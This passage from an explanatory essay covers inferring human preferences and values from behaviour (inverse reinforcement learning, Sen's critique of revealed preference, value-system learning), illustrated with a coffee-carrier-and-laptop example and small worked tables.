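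Writing down every possible bias is as difficult as writing down every feature, so one could instead use data to learn the planner, meaning how a person turns wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early attempt in which a flexible planner starts out as noisily rational and then adapts to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational person. Another version learns the planner from tasks where the person's goals are known, then uses it to infer their goals in other tasks. In a 2019 paper, Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a learned planner works better than assuming noisy rationality. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefit was very limited, which Shah and colleagues attributed to their neural network being less reliable than exact planning. The result is therefore better evidence about the tools of 2019 than about the idea, though Chan and colleagues did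 not offer a practical method either, since they measured only the possible gain from a correct model.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

Economists have met the same problem with beliefs. Rawat and Rust explain that behaviour cannot determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together without further restrictions. In the earlier example with 100 states and 4 actions, behaviour supplied too few numbers to determine even the rewards alone. Now the discount factor is also unknown, as are the 39,600 probabilities that describe what the person thinks each action leads to.

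The usual remedy is to assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies of events. The analyst can then estimate those frequencies and treat the beliefs as known. This is reasonable for someone who has crossed the same table many times, but it fails for the closed box. An analyst who assumes the demonstrator knew the box was empty will conclude from the detour that the demonstrator dislikes boxes, even if the demonstrator thought something was inside.

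Economists also often assume that they know the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, in every state. Rawat and Rust warn that if this assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly, and its predictions for new conditions may fail. A close fit is therefore no evidence that the assumption holds. Rawat and Rust add that some predictions do not depend on the assumption, so a learner may be able to forecast some responses without knowing which of the rewards that fit the behaviour are the true ones.

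The reverse approach is to choose a task in which the reward is not in doubt. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson and colleagues. A server presumably wants to win the game, so the researchers set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs could take, they could then use where each player served at each score to infer how the player thought serve location affected the chance of winning. The assumption about the reward is convincing for professionals, but it would be less convincing if Alice were playing Bob.

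In the coffee table example, a bet could also reveal the demonstrator's belief. If they accept even odds that the box contains a laptop, b is about 0.5, and a detour rate of 88% implies a penalty of 2. This assumes that they want to win the bet and that they act on the same belief when they carry the cup.

Researchers have also made progress on inferring the discount factor, where errors can be very misleading. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that researchers can identify both the rewards and the discount factors by observing experts with different planning horizons.

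### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Biased behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour if the learner knows about the bias. Suppose the learner knows that the demonstrator is certain that an empty box contains a laptop. Each detour around the box is then as good evidence that the demonstrator cares about laptops as a detour around a real laptop. If the demonstrator knew the box was empty, they would take the detour 12% of the time whether or not they cared about laptops, so the learner could not use their route to infer whether they did.

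Chan and colleagues found the same effect in their random environments. When the learner had the correct model, it inferred the reward better from an irrational person than from a rational one for at least one strength of every kind of irrationality except the one that distorts gains and losses (p < 0.001 for each). Over 30 steps, optimists were the most informative, followed by people with a distorted sense of their control over events and people whose actions were slightly noisy.

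The effect arises because a rational person often behaves the same way under different rewards. In the researchers' second environment, a slippery 5 × 5 grid with holes to avoid, one reward was worth 4 and the other either 1 or 0. A rational person went for the 4 in both cases, but a person who planned only five steps ahead went for the smaller reward only if it was worth 1, and that choice revealed its value.

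Chan and colleagues also proved that in some problems, rational behaviour provides no information about the reward, while some irrational way of choosing identifies it completely. Noise in a person's choices can be enough, because how often they choose each option shows how strongly they prefer it. The proof assumes that the learner knows these frequencies exactly, but a handful of trips gives only a rough estimate.

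The third test used a driving simulator in which a car had to deal with traffic ahead. The simulated driver had one of four rewards and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead.

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Score of a car using the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The learner gained almost no information from the driver who planned furthest ahead, because that driver merged between two other cars whatever their reward was. Its log loss was close to 1.386, the loss from guessing among four equally likely rewards. The short-sighted drivers also merged under most rewards, but left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. From the driver who planned 3 steps ahead, the learner gained about as much information as if it had narrowed the four rewards down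 to two.

The most informative driver leaves the road, which is bad driving, and a machine that copied that driver would do the same. A machine that infers the reward can plan further ahead than the person it learned from, but it needs an accurate model of the person's short-sightedness to do so. An approximate model usually did better than assuming noisy rationality, but it did not give the full advantage.

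Chan and colleagues suggest that people could learn to demonstrate tasks short-sightedly so that robots would learn more from the demonstrations. They did not test this, and someone trying to act short-sighted may not make the same mistakes as someone who really is short-sighted.

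## From feature preferences to values

Suppose the learner overcomes all these difficulties and infers the correct weights, −1 for each step of the path and −1 for each step near the laptop. The weights show that the demonstrator minds having coffee near this laptop and how many extra steps they will accept to avoid it, but not why they mind.

Philosophers distinguish between valuing something for its own sake (final value) and valuing it for what it leads to (instrumental value). Hardly anyone cares about the distance between a cup and a keyboard for its own sake, so the laptop feature almost certainly stands in for something else, which its weight does not identify. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI researchers use the word "reward" for both kinds of value, which makes them easy to confuse.

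### Three reasons for one detour

On every trip so far, the laptop was expensive, it belonged to a colleague, and the colleague was watching from a desk across the room. Any of these could be the demonstrator's reason for the detour. Three new scenes separate them:

- *A broken laptop.* The demonstrator's own old laptop, which is beyond repair, stands on the table. The colleague is watching and thinks it works.
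- *A borrowed paper notebook.* A cheap, blank notebook that belongs to the colleague lies where the laptop stood. Nobody else is in the room.
- *An empty office.* The colleague's working laptop is back on the table, but everyone else has gone home.

The table shows how often the demonstrator would take the detour if a single reason accounted for the whole penalty of 1 per step. The last row is for someone who avoids laptops for no further reason, as the learner's feature implies.

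| Reason for the detour | Original scene | Broken laptop | Borrowed notebook | Empty office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laptop is costly | 88% | 12% | 12% | 88% |
| It belongs to someone else | 88% | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| A colleague is watching | 88% | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| It is a laptop | 88% | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The learner's weights are correct for the original scene, but whichever of the three reasons is true, its predictions fail in at least one new scene. It needs all three scenes to tell the four rows apart, because leaving out any one makes two rows identical.

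People often have several reasons at once. If cost contributes 0.5 to the penalty and the other two reasons 0.25 each, the demonstrator takes the detour 27% of the time with the broken laptop, 27% with the notebook and 73% in the empty office. Each reason applies in exactly one of the broken-laptop and empty-office scenes, so if the three penalties add up, the detour rates in those two scenes must sum to 100%. For someone who avoids laptops just because they are laptops, the rates would sum to 176%, and the learner could infer that its list of reasons is incomplete.

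Even in the empty office, the demonstrator is not unobserved, because the learner is recording. Someone who worries about being watched may take the detour for that reason alone. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* describes the general problem that behaviour may serve a hidden strategic end, and that one of a person's preferences may be to conceal the others.

The reasons in the table may also be instrumental. Someone who avoids costly damage presumably wants the money for something, and further scenes could help identify what. A machine that will also tidy the desks after everyone has left needs to know more than the weight on laptops, which is enough for a machine that only carries coffee in this office during working hours.

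### Choice, preference and welfare

Economists have long disagreed about how much a person's choices reveal about their preferences. Suppose two colleagues share an office, and each carries coffee on a route whose direct path passes the other's laptop. Taking a detour lowers a person's utility by 2. Having coffee carried past their own laptop lowers it by 4, because they worry about a spill. Neither cares about the other's laptop, so each is better off by 2 going straight, whatever the other does. But if both go straight, each loses 4, whereas if both take the detour, each loses only 2. Both therefore benefit from a custom of going around laptops. A learner that watches them follow this custom will wrongly infer that each cares about the other's laptop.

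This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which the economist Amartya Sen used in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) to question whether behaviour reveals preferences. He argued that people can do better by their own standards if they all act as if they had different preferences. Their behaviour then reflects those preferences instead of their own.

*Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (Peter and Schmid, 2005) explains that the argument of *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) depends on separating three motives: narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment. A person acts from sympathy if another's misfortune makes them feel worse and they want to prevent it. They act from commitment if they do something because they think it is right, even though they expect that another choice would leave them better off. Suppose two people take the same detour to avoid damaging a colleague's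 laptop. One would be upset if the laptop were ruined, and acts from sympathy. The other wouldn't be upset but thinks that people should be careful with others' things, and acts from commitment. Their detours look the same, but only the sympathetic person expects to benefit from taking one.

Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when the second takes the large apple. When asked, the first boy says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. This reply would be fair if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of sympathy. His annoyance suggests that he would have chosen it out of politeness, and that he wanted the large one.

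Politeness can also make choices look inconsistent. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses another of Sen's examples, in which a guest declines the last apple in a bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. To an observer who records only fruit, the guest seems to prefer an apple to nothing only when there are two apples. The contradiction disappears once the observer knows that the guest does not want to take the last one. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concludes that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The test for stable tastes described earlier has the same limit.

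The philosopher Daniel Hausman accepts much of this but defines preference more broadly. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), he treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a ranking of the options by everything the person considers relevant, including duties and manners. By this definition, the committed coffee carrier does prefer the detour, and so do the two colleagues who follow the custom. Choice and preference still differ, because choice also depends on the person's beliefs, as with the empty box that the demonstrator thought held a laptop.

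Preferences also differ from welfare, because they can reflect duties and because people can be mistaken about what is good for them. Hausman therefore treats preferences as evidence about welfare only when people are looking after their own interests and are good judges of them. Even a perfectly estimated laptop weight shows only what the demonstrator will give up to protect the laptop, not whether doing so makes them better off.

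### The case for staying with choices

Defenders of revealed preference can reply that they never claimed to know anyone's motives. In classical utility theory, people have preferences and their choices follow from them. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of it. On this view, saying that the two colleagues prefer the detour means only that they take it. Hédoin writes in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* that present-day defenders of the theory consider Sen's objections harmless.

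There are good arguments for this position. An outsider can observe choices but not motives, and an economist can forecast the demand for laptops without knowing why people buy them. A defender can also account for the three new scenes, where the learner's predictions failed, because the evidence that separated the reasons there was more choices. If the defender describes the options in finer detail, so that "past a laptop while someone watches" and "past a laptop in an empty office" are different options, they can predict correctly without mentioning a motive.

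It is hard to know which details to include. The office's lighting, the day of the week and the colour of the cup also change from one trip to the next. An observer chose ownership and the watching colleague because people have reasons to care about them, and could not have got that list from choices alone. So the learner may need only data on choices to make predictions, but it still needs ideas about reasons to decide which choices to collect.

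The reply also leaves open what a machine should do with its predictions. If the demonstrator takes the detour only because a colleague is watching, a machine could predict this perfectly and still have to decide how to carry coffee past the laptop at night, when no one is watching.

### Preferences as a target for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply these objections to AI. They use "preferentist" for the cluster of views that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational machines should maximise expected utility, and that a machine serves people well if it satisfies their preferences. Both IRL and the methods that train language models on people's comparisons of answers rely on the first view.

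Their main objection is that preferences are not basic. A preference ranks one option above another without specifying in what respect it is better, whereas people form preferences by applying richer concepts, such as honesty, beauty or health. A learner that has only the preferences will find it hard to predict what the person would want in a new situation. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that attempts to correct preferences rely on outside judgements. For example, some economists exclude choices people make under the influence of addiction, but preference data do not show which influences to exclude.

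The learner could treat such concepts as additional features, giving "considerate" its own entry in φ and estimating its weight. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a reasonable start but raise two difficulties. The first is that many of these concepts, unlike the distance to a laptop, are not simple properties that can be measured in a scene. To judge whether an action is helpful, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made that easier.

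The other difficulty is that a weighted sum makes all values comparable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

The noisily rational model cannot represent such a gap. Suppose one path across the room endangers a laptop, another would wake a baby, and the demonstrator takes each half the time. The model treats the two paths as equally good, so if the path past the baby becomes one step shorter, it predicts at β = 1 that the demonstrator will take that path 73% of the time. But if the demonstrator cannot compare the two risks, the split may stay near 50%. A demonstrator who ignored path length would also keep splitting evenly, so the learner would first have to check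 that one step matters to them when the paths are otherwise the same.

As an alternative, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model a decision in three stages. The person evaluates the options separately under each value, combines the evaluations where they can, and then decides. How they combine them can depend on the context and can leave some pairs of options unranked. This model is closer to how people describe their own decisions, but the learner has to infer more from the same behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions alone may reveal too little about a person's concepts, and suggest that language models could supply approximate meanings for those concepts.

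They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost and a single reward function can represent the result. Carrying coffee is probably another such task. But they object to treating such a reward as a summary of what the person values in general. They think a general assistant should instead follow standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would have to agree on. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats the criticism two years later and adds that current training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

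### Learning a value system

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) keep the weighted sum but try to learn values explicitly. In their framework, a value starts as a label, such as "sustainability", and an alignment function defines its meaning by scoring how well each option serves it. Everyone in a society shares these functions, but people differ in their value systems, which are their overall rankings of the options. The learner represents each person's ranking with a set of weights on the values.

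In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through the city and a longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver with a weight of 2 on efficiency and 1 on sustainability gives the city route a total of −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so they take the motorway, even though efficiency has the larger weight and the city route is more efficient.

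Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such weights depend on the units. If we measured time in units half as long, all the efficiency scores would double, the same weights would give −9.2 and −9.6, and the driver would take the city route. Saying that efficiency matters twice as much to her is therefore meaningless unless we specify how efficiency is measured.

The method learns what each value means separately from how much weight a person gives it. First, experts compare pairs of trajectories on one value at a time and say how much better one is than the other. Demonstrations would be less informative here, because a person who always picks the best of three options never shows how the other two compare. A neural network then learns a reward for each value that reproduces the comparisons. Finally, the method keeps these rewards fixed and infers an individual's weights from their behaviour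 using maximum-entropy IRL.

The researchers tested this in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism (which includes not taking reckless risks) against proximity (saving people no matter what). After 10,000 comparisons per value, the learned meanings ranked more than 98% of test pairs correctly on average, and the estimated weights were almost exact. For example, the estimates for a firefighter with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 were 0.401 and 0.601.

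The other simulation used part of Shanghai's road network, with drivers who cared about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned weights reproduced every driver's routes exactly, but some of the weights were wrong.

| Driver | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

This driver does not care about sustainability at all, but the learner inferred that they do. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so different combinations of weights produce the same routes, as with the laptop and its owner. The error appears only when the learner compares routes the driver would never take. On random pairs of trajectories, the learned weights matched the driver's true ranking 95% of the time.

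Even the correct weights would not show why a driver behaves a certain way. The researchers defined sustainability in the simulation as low fuel consumption, so a driver who wants to save money on petrol has the same "value" as one who worries about the climate. The two would behave differently if fuel became free. Calling the feature "sustainability" makes it sound like something drivers value for its own sake, but the data don't show that they do.

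The assumption of shared meanings is also strong. Suppose a driver thinks of sustainability as keeping traffic out of residential streets, and tries hard to do so. A learner that measures sustainability by fuel use may assign it a low weight for this driver, even though the driver cares a great deal about sustainability and just defines it differently. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail in multicultural societies.

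The researchers also assume that people consider other things, such as their own needs and goals, only to break ties between options that serve their values equally well. They built the simulated drivers and firefighters to choose this way, and gave the learner the agents' exact policies instead of a limited number of demonstrations. The experiments show that the two-part method can recover values from agents with values of this form. The researchers have tried a similar framework on real data for single choices, but not yet for sequences of actions.

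### Asking for reasons

A learner can ask someone why they go around a laptop. The answer "Because it's Maria's" matches one row in the table of reasons, so the learner doesn't need new scenes to identify it. An answer can also give a reason the learner had not thought of, such as a promise to Maria, which new scenes would not have suggested.

But people may choose a reason because it sounds good. Someone who took the detour only because Maria was watching is unlikely to say so in front of her. Suppose 90% of people who care about others' property would answer "because it's Maria's", but so would 60% of those who were worried about being watched and 20% of those who were thinking of the cost. If the three motives were equally likely beforehand, that answer raises the probability that the person cares about others' property only to 53%. The probability that they were worried about being watched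 is still 35%.

The learner can then test the answer against behaviour. If the demonstrator is alone with Maria's notebook and takes the detour, the probability that they care about her property rises to 89%, compared with 79% if the learner had seen the detour but never asked. If they go straight past the notebook, the probability falls to 13%, and being watched becomes the most likely reason for their earlier detours.

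People can also be sincere but wrong about why they chose something. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that fast intuitions drive most moral judgements, with deliberate reasoning playing a smaller part. If he is right, people construct many of their reasons for such judgements afterwards.

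Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a reason can be useful even if it did not cause the action. It may be a justification the person stands by, and a machine acting for them could reasonably follow it. Suppose the demonstrator says people should be careful with other people's things, but goes straight past Maria's laptop when the office is empty. A learner predicting their next trip should rely on what they did, but a machine carrying their coffee at night might do better to follow what they said, since they would probably be embarrassed to see it copy them.

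Asking may also change the answer. A person who had never thought about why they avoid the laptop may settle on a reason when asked, and act on it from then on. The learner would then have helped create the value it reports, which raises Carroll and colleagues' question of which of a person's changing preferences should count.
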